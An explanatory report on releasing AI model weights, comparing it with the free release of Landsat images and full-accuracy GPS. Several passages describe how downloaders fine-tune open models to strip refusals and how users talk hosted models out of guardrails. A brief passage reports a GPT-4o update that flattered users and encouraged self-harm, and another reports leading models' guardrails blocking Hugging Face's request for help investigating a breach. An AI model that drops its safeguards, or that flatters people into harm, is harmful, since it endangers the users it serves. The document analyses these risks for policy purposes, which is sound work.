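# What open scientific data releases show about releasing AI model weights

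## What it means to release data or model weights

Open release means giving a resource to anyone who wants it, free or at the cost of delivery, when its owner could have sold it, restricted it or kept it secret. Governments, research funders and laboratories have done this with satellite images, positioning signals, human genome sequences, nuclear science and predicted protein structures. AI developers now face the same choice with model weights, the learned numbers that make a model work. A company that has trained a frontier model, one at or near the highest capability reached at the time, can publish the weights for anyone to download. It can instead offer hosted access, which lets people use the model on the company's servers, where the company can monitor, limit or stop their use. It can also grant controlled access, which admits only approved users under terms the company can enforce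 or end, or it can postpone the decision.

Over a few weeks from August 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai released its model GLM-5.3 in three stages. It first gave selected security partners access in controlled settings, then offered broader hosted access, and released the weights last, after finishing its safety evaluations. This sequence comes from *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.ai wrote with the AI safety organisation Concordia AI, so it is partly the developer's own account. Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls because the model was so capable at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia, said that to his knowledge no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified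 such a delay on safety grounds before, as reported in eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

The case for delay is that a developer can release a model's weights later but can't recall them once they are out. However, people who would have used the model go without it while the developer waits, and the delay protects nobody if a rival publishes a comparable model in the meantime. That is a real possibility, since *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that open models trail the best closed ones by only several months. Developers do change their release terms from version to version, as the analyst firm RedMonk (2026) found for OpenAI, Meta and Moonshot, but a stricter policy doesn't affect existing copies of the previous model.

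### What a downloader receives

A language model converts text into numbers and passes them through many layers of arithmetic to compute a probability for every possible next fragment of text. The weights are the numbers that this arithmetic applies to the input. Training adjusts the weights little by little until the predictions become good, so they store what the model has learned. In *Untangling AI Openness*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma compare a model's source code to a building's blueprint and its weights to the furniture, which decides how people use the place.

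Training a model takes far more computing power than copying its weights. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger of those two open models took 2.1 million hours of processor time to train. Its weights take up about 61 gibibytes, so they fit on a portable drive, and the model runs on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. GLM-5.3 is harder to run because it has 753 billion weights, compared with 117 billion for the OpenAI model. Economists call computing power a complement, meaning something else a user needs before the released resource is useful. Tse and colleagues infer that, for frontier models, the risk of malicious modification comes mainly from well-resourced actors. This is less reassuring than it might be because, as they also point out, one capable team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for everyone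 else.

Someone who holds the weights can run the model in private, which matters to a hospital that is not allowed to send patient records to an outside company. They can copy it and pass it on. They can also fine-tune it (train it further) to add an ability, such as handling a neglected language, or to remove a behaviour they dislike. In early September 2026, the *GLM-5.3* page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face showed 410,074 downloads in the previous month. Users had already posted 37 compressed versions and three fine-tuned ones.

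Fine-tuning also lets a downloader remove a model's refusals. The developer of a hosted model can protect it by filtering its inputs and outputs and by training it to decline certain requests. A downloader can simply not run the filters, and can undo the safety training by changing the weights. Fine-tuning on a small set of harmful examples can be enough. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards. OpenAI acknowledged that determined attackers could train the refusals out of the model it released, and that it could not add protections or revoke access after release.

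Filtering hazardous material out of the training data holds up better, because it leaves an attacker nothing to restore. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) rates such filtering as ten times as effective as defences added after training. However, a user can still give the model the missing information at the time of use. Hosting a model doesn't fully protect it either. Users also talk hosted models out of their refusals, and customers have used hosts' paid fine-tuning services to override the guardrails.

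Hosting a model and releasing its weights differ in what the developer can do afterward. A host can update its filters, cut off a customer, study the logs or shut the system down (Zhang, 2026, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*). In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, which had more than three million downloads a month and which OpenAI had no way to recall. Hosting sites can take a file down, which stops many casual users, but this is not recall, which means ending other people's ability to use something after its release.

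Both sides of the dispute over open weights accept that a release cannot be undone. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a July industry letter whose signatories include Amazon, Meta and Nvidia, argues for open weights but concedes that once released they are "beyond the original developer's control". Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, replied that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good, but that nobody can withdraw the dangerous ones. The two sides disagree about whether losing control is a defect. Supporters see it as the main attraction because no single company can then decide who uses a model or how, as Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) observed. They can cite a recent case to show that a power to recall a model from criminals is also a power to recall it from everyone. In 2026 the US Commerce Department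 forced Anthropic to take two hosted models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, offline, and legitimate customers lost access along with everyone else.

### How weights differ from a dataset

Open data are data that anyone may obtain, copy, use and share, free or for the cost of delivery. A dataset records facts, such as what a patch of ground looked like on a certain day or the order of the bases in a gene, and its users must know how to apply them. Model weights can be run to perform tasks, so they provide some of the skill that a dataset's user must supply. According to eWeek, Z.ai's public ledger lists 2,436 security flaws that its models found across 269 open-source projects, and anyone who has the weights can run the same kind of model on code they choose.

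The distinction between data and model weights is not always clear. A virus's genome is a record of facts, but a laboratory can also use it to build the virus. That requires a laboratory and its staff, which are probably harder to get than the rented computing power needed to use model weights.

People can learn more from a dataset by combining it with others, but only model weights can gain abilities through further training after release. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 from the same base model as GLM-5.2, which was already open, and every improvement came from further training. The score on ExploitBench, a test of building working attacks on real software, rose from 24.4 to 54.4. Outsiders had the same starting point, but most could not have done the same because few had Z.ai's training environments or computing budget. Still, anyone who judged GLM-5.2 by its score at release would have underestimated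 what its weights could do after more training.

Weights are also harder to read than data. A user who doubts an entry in a table can look at it, but a user who doubts a model's answer finds billions of numbers, none of which corresponds to a fact in any obvious way. The natural place to look is the training data. A model has open weights if anyone can download them, whether or not the data and code are released too, and most developers of such models don't release the training data. James Landay, who directs Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), calls weights without training data "open distribution" in HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026). To find out whether a model amplifies a bias or merely repeats it, a researcher has to compare the model with its training data. Outsiders also need the data to check whether it included the test questions, which would make the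 published scores too high.

### Marginal risk

Whether releasing a model made anything worse depends on what people could already do without it, so a list of harmful things the model can do does not settle the question. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes measuring marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what was already possible. If an open model gives accurate information about a dangerous pathogen, but the same information is on Wikipedia, the release adds very little risk. Fake sexual images of real people, however, used to take some skill with photo-editing software. Once somebody shares an image model fine-tuned on a particular person, a complete novice can make such images of that person. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues judged the marginal risk in this case to be considerable.

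In Kapoor and colleagues' procedure, the analyst first names the threat and who would carry it out. The analyst then describes the risk and the defences that existed before the release, looks for evidence that the release increased the risk, asks how easily society could defend against that increase, and states the assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues applied this procedure to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete. They added that these studies were not necessarily wrong, but did not on their own show an increase in risk.

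An estimate of marginal risk depends on the baseline. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI fine-tuned the model for biological and cyber misuse, then compared the biological results with those of existing open models. On most of the tests, at least one existing model came close to the fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b without being fine-tuned for misuse itself. OpenAI concluded that the release would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology. That conclusion is sound as a statement about marginal risk, but the baseline consisted of earlier releases, each of which may have looked harmless next to the one before. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this the "boiling frog" problem, in which increments that are each acceptable can add up to a total that nobody would have accepted at the start. A developer who relies on marginal risk therefore also needs to compare the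 accumulated risk with a fixed limit.

As its authors acknowledge, the method also provides no way to weigh the added risk against the added benefit, so a developer cannot use it alone to decide whether to publish.

### Three questions and the evidence that can answer them

The benefits of openness, like its risks, should be measured against the next best form of access. Opening a very valuable resource can add little if most users would otherwise have paid for it or passed an approval process. In AI research, the added benefit varies widely by use. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) reviews the ways scientists use language models. A researcher who wants to show that some model can do a task, or who wants candidate solutions that she can check herself, loses nothing by using a hosted model. Measurements of a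 hosted model's performance are less reliable because hosts change their models. On one test of recognising prime numbers, scores differed by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's models. Research on a model's internal workings requires the weights, and sometimes the training data as well.

Another question is who misused the resource. To answer it, we need to know who did what and have some reason to think they depended on the open version. Fears that critics voiced beforehand do not count as misuse. A lack of reported misuse is weaker evidence of safety for open weights than for a hosted model, because a host has logs, while the publisher of a file cannot see what people do with it.

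Finally, releases differ in how far the owner can undo them. An owner can stop an ongoing supply, such as a signal or a stream of new records. After handing out copies, however, the owner can only refuse to hand out more and hope that existing holders cooperate.

Evidence on these questions varies in quality. Randomised trials would provide the best evidence, and researchers studying AI misuse run something close to them, called "uplift studies", in which some participants get a model and others get only the internet. Nobody randomised access to historical data releases, so the strongest evidence about them usually comes from natural experiments, in which outside events rather than the researcher decided who got access. For example, if a legal accident opens one archive and leaves a very similar one closed, openness probably caused any later difference in use between them.

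Contingent valuation, in which a researcher asks users what they would pay for the resource, ranks second. It yields a figure in money, which few other methods do, but the payment is hypothetical, so respondents have no reason to answer carefully. The usual question also measures the value of the resource as a whole, without separating out the value of its being open.

A before-and-after trend is even weaker evidence. Downloads nearly always rise when a price falls to zero, but they also rise when computers get cheaper or a field becomes popular. Download counts are also a poor measure of benefit. The 410,074 downloads of GLM-5.3 show a lot of interest, but one laboratory may have made dozens of them, and a hundred people may share a single copy.

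Anecdotes are the weakest kind of evidence. Axios reported that when Hugging Face investigated a breach of its systems in 2026, guardrails on the leading US models blocked its requests for help, and the company used the open model GLM-5.2 instead. This was a real benefit of openness over hosted access, but one case doesn't show how common such benefits are. Anecdotes of misuse deserve somewhat more weight than anecdotes of benefit, because one documented case shows that a harm can happen, and if the harm is rare and very large, there may never be enough cases to measure a trend.

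## Landsat: satellite images made free in 2008

Landsat is a series of American satellites that has photographed the Earth's land surface since 1972. NASA builds and launches the satellites, and the US Geological Survey (USGS) distributes the images. Each image, or scene, covers a block of land about 115 miles on each side. Researchers often use the archive to see how a place has changed, such as how far a city has spread, so a typical study needs several scenes of the same block. The images have been cheap, expensive and free at different times, so it is possible to compare how people used them at each price.

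### Prices and use

In 1979 a digital image from Landsat 2 cost $200, according to USGS. Congress later decided that sales should support the programme, and a 1984 law moved distribution to the private sector. According to *Improving data access democratizes and diversifies science* (Nagaraj, Shears and de Vaan, 2020), a private company took over in 1985, charged $4,400 an image and prohibited customers from sharing their copies. USGS gives the company's price as $4,000 in 1995, while the National Geospatial Advisory Committee's *Evaluation of a Range of Landsat Data Cost Sharing Models* (2019) gives $6,000, up from $2,800 under the previous government operator. Part of the increase since 1979 reflected better images, because the newer satellites had a resolution of 30 metres instead of 80.

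Congress repealed the 1984 law in 1992. In 1995 the price fell to $2,500, and scientists could share images with one another for free. USGS charged $600 a scene after it launched Landsat 7 with NASA in 1999. In 2008 it made new images free, and by 2009 the whole archive was free online.

While images were expensive, researchers used very few. John Schott, a professor at the Rochester Institute of Technology, told USGS that for years his graduate students each based their work on a single image because they could afford no more. In 1990 California set out to map more than 40 million acres of hardwood rangeland. Images from one date cost over $200,000, so the state bought only one set, although a second set from another season would have helped it tell evergreen from deciduous trees.

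Users obtained 53 scenes a day from the archive before the images became free in 2008, and 5,775 a day afterwards, about 109 times as many. The earlier figure is consistent with sales revenue. The government earned $11 million from images in 2002, which at $600 each is about 18,000 scenes, or 50 a day. Making the images free meant giving up roughly that much revenue a year, a small amount compared with the cost of building and launching Landsat 8, which was about $900 million according to the committee's figures.

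Delivery also became easier, which probably explains some of the increase. Staff had been filling orders by hand and writing the images to CDs, and now users could download them.

### What cheaper access did for research

The best evidence on access concerns the smaller opening of 1995. Nagaraj and colleagues collected about 24,000 publications that used or mentioned Landsat between 1975 and 2005. They used software to find place names in the titles and abstracts, then used those names to match the papers to blocks of land.

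Clouds and technical faults had left some blocks with many good images and others with few. Cheaper access should make more difference where there are more images to buy. The researchers therefore counted the good images of each block as of 1985, split the blocks at the median, and compared how the two groups changed after 1995:

effect = (change in papers on high-coverage blocks) − (change in papers on low-coverage blocks)

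The method compares each block with its own past, so any lasting preference scientists had for some places over others doesn't bias the result. Worldwide growth in science doesn't bias it either, as long as that growth affected both groups equally.

By this measure, better access tripled the number of papers per block per year and raised the chance that a block had any paper in a given year by about half. The number of highly cited papers rose sixfold, but that figure is based on far fewer papers, about one a year for every 500 blocks. The threefold and sixfold figures compare the two groups of blocks, so they don't mean that Landsat research as a whole tripled.

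Several other explanations fail. The result holds without the Chinese blocks, so it doesn't merely reflect the growth of Chinese science. New images arriving after 1995 don't explain it either. Landsat papers also grew in number faster than a sample of more than 50,000 other papers in earth and environmental science. Cheaper computers are harder to rule out, since they too would have helped most where there were many images to process.

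The 1995 change was a partial opening. A study of three places at two dates needs six images, which cost $26,400 before the change and $15,000 after it. Researchers could spend even less by borrowing images from colleagues, and Nagaraj and colleagues suspect that the right to share mattered more than the lower price. Both changes happened at once, so Nagaraj and colleagues' study can't separate their effects. It also can't show what happened when the price fell from $600 to zero in 2008. By then, many of the people high prices had kept out may already have been using the images.

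The change also affected who did the research. Researchers who had not published with Landsat data in the expensive years introduced 3,982 new study locations after 1995, twice as many as established users. Many of them came from poorer countries or lower-ranked universities, and they tended to study places near home. One Chinese study used Landsat to track a freshwater snail that spreads disease in Sichuan, a subject Western researchers might well have ignored. Nagaraj and colleagues present these patterns as descriptive and do not support them with the causal design they used for their main result. The patterns fit earlier research on other inputs to science, such as the finding that the company Celera held back later work by restricting its gene data.

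### What the images did for gold exploration

*The Private Impact of Public Maps* (Nagaraj, 2015) uses the same chance delays from cloud and equipment problems to study gold discovery. Landsat mapped some blocks early in the programme and others up to a decade later. The paper compares the two groups using a database of major gold finds between 1950 and 1990. The images are too coarse to show a deposit, but they cover wide areas and can reveal large geological features that help a company decide where to look.

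Once Landsat had mapped a block, companies were almost twice as likely to report a discovery there. Nagaraj estimated the gain at about $17 million per mapped block over 15 years. Small exploration firms benefited most, making 5.8 times as many discoveries, compared with 1.7 times as many for larger companies. The small firms' share of discoveries rose from about one in ten before Landsat to one in four in the blocks that benefited from it.

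The effect was almost three times as strong where local policy supported mining through secure property rights and clear regulation. Where institutions were poor, the images helped large companies but not small ones. Good institutions made the images more useful, much as computing power makes model weights more useful.

This study compares having an image with having none, not a free image with an expensive one. It is therefore good evidence that Landsat was valuable but much weaker evidence about the value of making its images free, although people cite it as evidence for open data. In the last years the data cover, companies had to pay EOSAT, the private distributor, for images. A company that stood to gain anything like $17 million from a block would presumably have paid $4,400 for a picture of it.

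### The $25.6 billion valuation

Supporters of Landsat can cite a USGS estimate of $25.6 billion for its economic value in 2023, up from $3.45 billion in 2017. *Landsat's Economic Value increases to $25.6 Billion in 2023* multiplies 65.6 million scenes by $390 each.

The value per scene comes largely from surveys. For the 2017 estimate, Straub, Koontz and Loomis (2019), in *Economic Valuation of Landsat Imagery*, asked users to imagine that Landsat was no longer available and that any replacement had to come out of their existing budget. They then asked whether users would pay a certain amount for one equivalent scene, with the amount chosen at random from 13 values between $55 and $4,400. They repeated the question with a higher amount for people who said yes and a lower amount for people who said no.

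Straub and colleagues used the answers to estimate what share of users would pay each price. Half of the American users would pay $56. The mean was much higher, at $183, because a few users would pay a great deal. The mean also depended on where the researchers cut off their estimated curve, which never quite falls to zero. They chose $3,300, the highest amount that anyone had accepted. They then multiplied the mean by the number of scenes.

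| Year | Scenes (millions) | Mean value per scene | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 2.9 | $751 | $2.19 billion |
| 2017, without cloud vendors | 18.1 | $191 | $3.45 billion |
| 2017, with cloud vendors | 22.1 | $189 | $4.18 billion |
| 2023 | 65.6 | $390 | $25.6 billion |

Between 2017 and 2023 the total value grew by a factor of 7.4, because the number of scenes grew by a factor of 3.6 and the value per scene doubled. At the 2017 value per scene, the extra scenes would have added about $9 billion. The higher value per scene would have added $3.6 billion if the number of scenes had not changed. The remaining $9.5 billion comes from the increase in value per scene across the extra scenes. The 2023 count includes use in the cloud, so the 2017 figure that includes downloads by cloud vendors is probably the fairer starting point. Measured from that figure, the total rose about sixfold.

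The counting methods also differ. The 2017 figure counts scenes that users downloaded, while for 2023 USGS took the total volume of data accessed, by download or in the cloud, and divided it by the size of an average scene. Much of this use is now automated. In 2023 USGS expected more than 17 billion accesses that year to the copy of the archive on Amazon's cloud, or about 260 for each of the 65.6 million scenes.

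A survey answer about one scene probably does not apply to use of this kind. Straub and colleagues found that the more scenes people downloaded, the less they would pay for each. Long-standing users who took few scenes valued them at an average of $332 each, while newer users who took many valued them at $89. The total, however, multiplies the average across users by the number of scenes, even though heavy users, who value each scene less, account for most of them. If one person takes 10 scenes worth $332 each and another takes 10,000 worth $89 each, their scenes are worth about $890,000 in total. Multiplying the average of the two values by all 10,010 scenes gives $2.1 million.

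Budgets are another difficulty. A research group that processes 10,000 scenes would owe $3.9 million at $390 a scene. Few groups could pay that, and the rest would use fewer images. Some respondents to the 2018 survey said they could not pay for all the scenes they needed.

The survey values may also be too low. A fifth of respondents refused to pay even $1, and Straub and colleagues excluded them, assuming they were protesting against the idea of a fee. Others may have understated their value for the same reason. Europe had also begun giving away similar images from its Sentinel-2 satellites, so people may have stated only what Landsat was worth to them beyond the free alternative. That would help explain why the value per scene fell by three quarters between 2011 and 2017. All the totals also leave out some people who benefit indirectly, such as farmers, who USGS says save $300 million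 a year on flood insurance because of better maps.

Some errors therefore raise the estimates and others lower them, and the response rate was only 16% outside the federal government. The lower bound for 2017 was $1.4 billion, less than half of the published estimate. Landsat is probably worth billions of dollars a year to its users, but the increase to $25.6 billion depends too much on how automated use is counted to show that the images became seven times as valuable.

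### The value of the images being free

These totals don't separate the value of the images from the value of their being free. In *Valuing geospatial information*, Loomis, Koontz and colleagues (2015) calculated both from the survey of users in 2011. The images were worth $1.8 billion a year to American users. A fee of $100 a scene would have caused an efficiency loss of $37.5 million a year, about 2% of the images' value.

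The second number is so much smaller because most of the value goes to people who would pay the fee. If a user who values a scene at $900 pays $100 for it, that $100 moves from the user to the government, and society as a whole loses nothing. Society loses only when the fee stops someone from using a scene. Someone who values a scene at $60 won't pay $100, so the $60 of benefit is lost, although providing the scene would have cost almost nothing. Each lost use is worth less than $100, so a loss of $37.5 million means that the fee would have deterred at least 375,000 of the 2.38 million American downloads, and probably many more.

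This is compatible with the later survey, from which Straub and colleagues concluded that more than half of users might refuse to pay even a small fee. They estimated that half of American users would leave at $56 a scene and 83% at $183. A fee can drive away most users and still preserve most of the value, because the users who leave are those who value the images least. If the half who would leave at $56 had accounted for half of American users' downloads in 2017, the loss would have been at most $315 million, or 15% of the estimated value to American users. The share lost could be higher, because the users most likely to leave were those who downloaded the most.

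By the economists' estimates, openness accounted for between 2% and perhaps 20% of Landsat's value to its direct users. The same comparison applies to open weights and hosted models.

But this accounting probably understates what openness adds, so the economists' 2% is better read as a minimum than as a measure of what society would lose. It values each image at what its user would pay, and a doctoral student with no budget can pay very little, even for an image that leads to an important discovery. The 1995 evidence suggests that such people matter, since newcomers opened up most of the new study locations. The accounting also leaves out people who benefit from a user's work without downloading anything.

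### Could attackers use public maps?

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American agencies began removing maps and other geographic information from their websites because they feared terrorists would use it to choose targets. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which supplies maps and imagery to the US military, asked the research organisation RAND whether the fear was justified. RAND's *Publicly Available Federal Geospatial Information of Little Unique Use to Terrorists* (2004) summarises the resulting report, *Mapping the Risks*.

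RAND's researchers first worked out what attackers would need to know by imagining attacks on a range of American sites. They then identified 465 federal programmes and initiatives that released geographic information, and examined 629 databases that seemed likely to cover sensitive sites such as power plants and dams. For each database, they asked whether it would help an attacker and whether the same information was available elsewhere. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed much the same test 20 years later for the marginal risk of AI models.

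RAND found that about 6% of the databases were potentially useful to an attacker, and that fewer than 1% were both useful and hard to replace. Agencies had already withdrawn all four databases in the second group. None of the public information was critical to an attack. Attackers would mostly need more detailed and current information than the databases held, and they could get it from trade journals, street maps or a visit to the site. RAND also recommended weighing the security gained by withholding information against what everyone else who used it would lose.

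The result is reassuring about Landsat, whose pixels are 30 metres across and whose satellites pass over a given place only every week or so. But RAND left out new information that someone might create by combining sources, which is one of the main things people do with maps. RAND also cautions in *America's Publicly Available Geospatial Information* that attackers could still exploit existing or future public data.

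The study was also done four years before the Landsat images became free, and it assesses only what attackers could do with public data, so it doesn't establish that nobody has misused the images. USGS asks people to register before they download, but registration reveals little about how they use an image, and many people now get Landsat data from companies such as Google and Amazon.

### The attempt to bring back fees

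In early 2017, leaders of the Interior Department, which oversees USGS, asked the agency to consider charging for Landsat data again. USGS passed the question to the Landsat Advisory Group, part of the National Geospatial Advisory Committee, and in August 2018 widened the question to include other ways of sharing the cost. In June 2019, the committee advised against any fee for images like those from Landsat 8 and 9.

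It expected a fee to raise little money, and possibly less than the fee would cost to collect. Much of the revenue would only have moved from one part of the government to another, because some of the largest users were federal agencies. Charging also faced legal obstacles. The 1992 law limits the price to the cost of filling a user's request, and the government can't copyright its own images, so it has few ways to stop buyers from passing them on.

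The committee considered several narrower ways to charge for images. One was to charge only for images from future satellites, but most users could switch to Sentinel-2. Another was to charge only companies, but they could have got free copies from a university or an agency. Government users, including those responding to disasters, would have paid most of the fees for the newest images and for thermal images, which show heat and aren't available from Sentinel-2. The committee did not rule out selling sharper images or images taken to order, but warned that this would be hard to do and would compete with private companies.

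The advisory group included people from Google, Esri and Maxar, companies that distribute or build on Landsat data. All its members supported free access, so their revenue forecasts deserve some caution. The point about copies is harder to dispute, because several organisations already held the archive and were giving it away. If USGS had charged for the old images, users could have gone to one of those organisations instead.

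The government had successfully restricted access once before, in 1985, and the rapid growth in research papers using Landsat stopped. But in 1985 large files needed mainframe computers, few people held copies, and nobody else offered comparable images for free. By 2019 all of this had changed, partly because of the free release. *Benefits of the free and open Landsat data policy* (Zhu, Wulder and colleagues, 2019) credits the release with encouraging similar policies abroad, including that of Copernicus, the European programme that runs Sentinel-2. Zhu, Wulder and colleagues belonged to the official Landsat science team and were defending the policy, but the advisers' case against fees also relied heavily on the European images.

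The government could still have charged for new images or stopped taking them. But by August 2018 users had downloaded more than 80 million scenes from USGS, and they would have kept those copies even if the government had introduced a fee.

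## GPS: full civilian accuracy from 2000

The Global Positioning System (GPS) is a group of American military satellites that broadcast the time and their own positions. A receiver compares signals from at least four satellites to calculate its position and set its clock. The civilian signal is free, like Landsat images. But users can keep a Landsat image once they download it, while a GPS receiver needs a fresh signal for every position it calculates. The US government could therefore still change what everyone received after it had opened the system.

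In a founding memo of 1973, the deputy defense secretary asked the designers of GPS to consider civilian needs. President Reagan's statement in 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course, is popularly credited with opening GPS to civilians, but Weeden (2025), a space policy analyst at the Aerospace Corporation, found no directive behind it that changed the programme. Until 2000, the military deliberately gave civilians a worse signal than its own.

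### The deliberate error and its removal

Selective Availability was a random error that the US military added to the civilian GPS signal. It made a receiver's calculated position wander up to 100 metres from the true one, and occasionally further, according to Aviation Today's *The Real Reason Selective Availability Was Turned Off* (2000). The armed forces had a separate encrypted signal without this error.

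President Clinton announced the end of the deliberate error in civilian GPS signals on 1 May 2000, and the Air Force removed it just after midnight in Washington. Accuracy improved worldwide within a minute or two, and nobody needed a new receiver. *Civilian Benefits of Discontinuing Selective Availability* predicted that accuracy would improve from within 100 metres to within 20. At a reference station in Erlanger, Kentucky, 95% of the calculated positions fell within a radius of 45 metres on 1 May and 6.3 metres on 3 May, according to *Data From the First Week Without Selective Availability*. The station used two frequencies to correct for delays in the upper atmosphere, which most civilian receivers could not do, so ordinary users probably got somewhat less accuracy.

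### Why the government accepted the risk

American forces used GPS to guide precision weapons, and officials did not want an enemy to do the same. By 2000, however, the error gave little protection because users had learned to cancel it. A station at a precisely surveyed point can measure the signal's error and broadcast a correction to nearby receivers. Corrections from the US Coast Guard let ships find their position to within 1 to 3 metres, according to *Frequently Asked Questions About Selective Availability* (2001). That was more accurate than the basic signal even after the error was removed.

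Meanwhile, the Department of Transportation was building a system to broadcast corrections by satellite across the country to help aircraft navigate. Weeden points out that one part of the government was paying to undo the work of another. Pilots and surveyors who needed high accuracy could get it, so the error mainly affected people with simple receivers, such as hikers and drivers. A capable enemy could presumably have set up its own correction station. Removing the error therefore added much less risk than it would have if enemies had no other way to get accurate positions.

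The military also wanted a replacement for the error before giving it up. In 1996 Clinton had promised to end Selective Availability within ten years, giving the Pentagon time to develop ways to block the civilian signal in a chosen region, whereas Selective Availability could only degrade it everywhere at once. Arthur Money, an assistant secretary of defense, ordered a plan for removing the error in December 1998, and working groups from the armed services and intelligence agencies spent 14 months on it. A test finally convinced them shortly before they reported in February 2000. In the White House's *Press Briefing by Neal Lane* (2000), Money said that the only obstacle had been proving that the military could block the signal regionally. He gave the Balkans as an example of a region where it might do so without affecting users in Athens or Berlin.

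In *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals*, Clinton (2000) cited threat assessments that expected "minimal impact on national security". Outsiders could not check these assessments because Money refused to explain how regional blocking worked or how large an area it covered.

Commercial rivalry may have influenced the timing. The European Union had started a satellite navigation programme, Galileo, in 1999, and a better free American signal would weaken the case for it. An official at the briefing denied that foreign systems had driven the change, but *Valuing Diffuse Global Public Goods from Satellite Constellations* (Ricanati, 2025) reports that people familiar with the decision have said Galileo was part of the reason.

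### What the extra accuracy was worth

*Economic Benefits of the Global Positioning System (GPS)* (O'Connor, Gallaher and colleagues, 2019), a report from the research institute RTI International, gives the best-known estimate of the value of GPS. It puts the benefits to the US private sector at about $1.4 trillion between 1984 and 2017. The researchers consulted nearly 200 experts to work out what each of ten industries would have used if civilians had never had GPS. They concluded that most would have used an expanded version of Loran, an older navigation system that relied on radio transmitters on the ground. They valued the advantage of GPS over each industry's alternative using cost savings, extra output, or what people would pay for the improvement. Where the alternative would have been adequate, as in most shipping, they counted almost no benefit.

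O'Connor and colleagues describe the result as a rough order of magnitude and give a range of $903 billion to $1.8 trillion. Half of the total, $686 billion, comes from telecommunications and is based on what consumers would pay for faster wireless connections. A calculation based on what phone companies would pay for radio spectrum gives only $81 billion. That would lower the total to about $750 billion, below the published range.

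Like the Landsat valuation, this estimate values the whole resource. It compares GPS with no civilian GPS, so it can't show what people gained when the signal became more accurate in 2000. Most of the telecommunications benefit probably did not depend on that change. Phone networks use GPS as a clock, and most of the wireless standards that O'Connor and colleagues list allow timing errors of one to 13 microseconds. Radio waves travel 300 metres in a microsecond, so a position error of 100 metres corresponds to a timing error of about a third of a microsecond. The change may have helped wired networks, where some clocks have to be accurate to a tenth of a microsecond.

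Surveyors account for another $48 billion. Many of them need positions accurate to less than a metre, so they used corrections both before and after 2000.

The accuracy change is more likely to account for some of the $541 billion from tracking vehicle fleets and from location services on phones. A 100-metre error can place a car on the wrong one of two parallel roads, while a 20-metre error is often small enough to tell them apart. But without the change, phones could probably have received corrections over the mobile network. These services also needed other technology that hardly existed in 2000, such as cheap smartphones and fast wireless connections. About 90% of the total benefit came after 2010.

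Growth in the use of GPS after 2000 is weak evidence too, because use was already growing quickly. There were more than 4 million users when Clinton made his announcement, according to the White House's *Improving the Civilian Global Positioning System (GPS)* (2000), and an official at the briefing said the market was doubling every two or three years. Some new uses did follow immediately. On 3 May somebody hid the first geocache, a container that other people look for using its published coordinates.

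Few researchers have tried to isolate the effect of the accuracy change. Ricanati measured how many minutes domestic US flights lost against their schedules between departure and arrival. In 1999, flights after 2 May lost an average of 0.96 minutes more than flights earlier in the year. In 2000, the increase was only 0.35 minutes. Both figures allow for bad weather, estimated roughly from the share of flights cancelled. Ricanati attributed the difference of 0.62 minutes per flight to better GPS. Using the government's value of $28.60 per hour of passenger time, Ricanati estimated a saving of $183 million in the first year. The estimate rose to $268 million when Ricanati let the effect vary with flight length and time since the change.

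This design is much weaker than the Landsat comparison, because all flights got the better signal on the same day in 2000. Anything else that improved punctuality later in 2000, but not in 1999, would look like an effect of GPS. Airlines could also have improved the figures by scheduling more time for each flight, although Ricanati thinks that is unlikely over such a short period. The result depends on airlines being able to use the extra accuracy at once, but Aviation Today reported in July 2000 that most users would notice little difference in daily operations. The $268 million estimate is therefore tentative, and it covers only airline passengers in one country. Ricanati suspects that the full benefit was billions of dollars a year, which is plausible, but nobody has measured it.

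### Hostile use and attacks on the signal

One US Navy official compared the effect of Selective Availability to the difference between dropping a bomb in a stadium and dropping it in the players' huddle. But Weeden concluded in an earlier cost-benefit analysis, cited by Ricanati, that GPS was already accurate enough to aim most weapons. Weeden's history of GPS policy mentions no attack that depended on the 2000 improvement, but that is only weak evidence that there were none. The satellites receive nothing back from ordinary users, so the operator has no record of who uses the signal or why. Even if investigators found a GPS receiver in an enemy missile, they would have to show that the missile would have missed with the old signal, with or without corrections.

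Attacks on GPS itself are much better documented. Jamming drowns out the satellites with radio noise, and spoofing sends false signals that make a receiver calculate the wrong position. In 2024 spoofing affected more than 1,500 flights a day, mostly around the Middle East, the Black Sea and Russia, according to a report by the aviation group OpsGroup that Weeden cites. Armies at war were mostly trying to mislead each other's drones and missiles, and the airliners were flying nearby. Ricanati describes how Russian jamming kept an Azerbaijan Airlines flight from landing at its destination in 2024. A missile then struck the plane on its way back, and it crashed. Some attackers have much smaller aims, such as stopping an employer from tracking the truck they drive.

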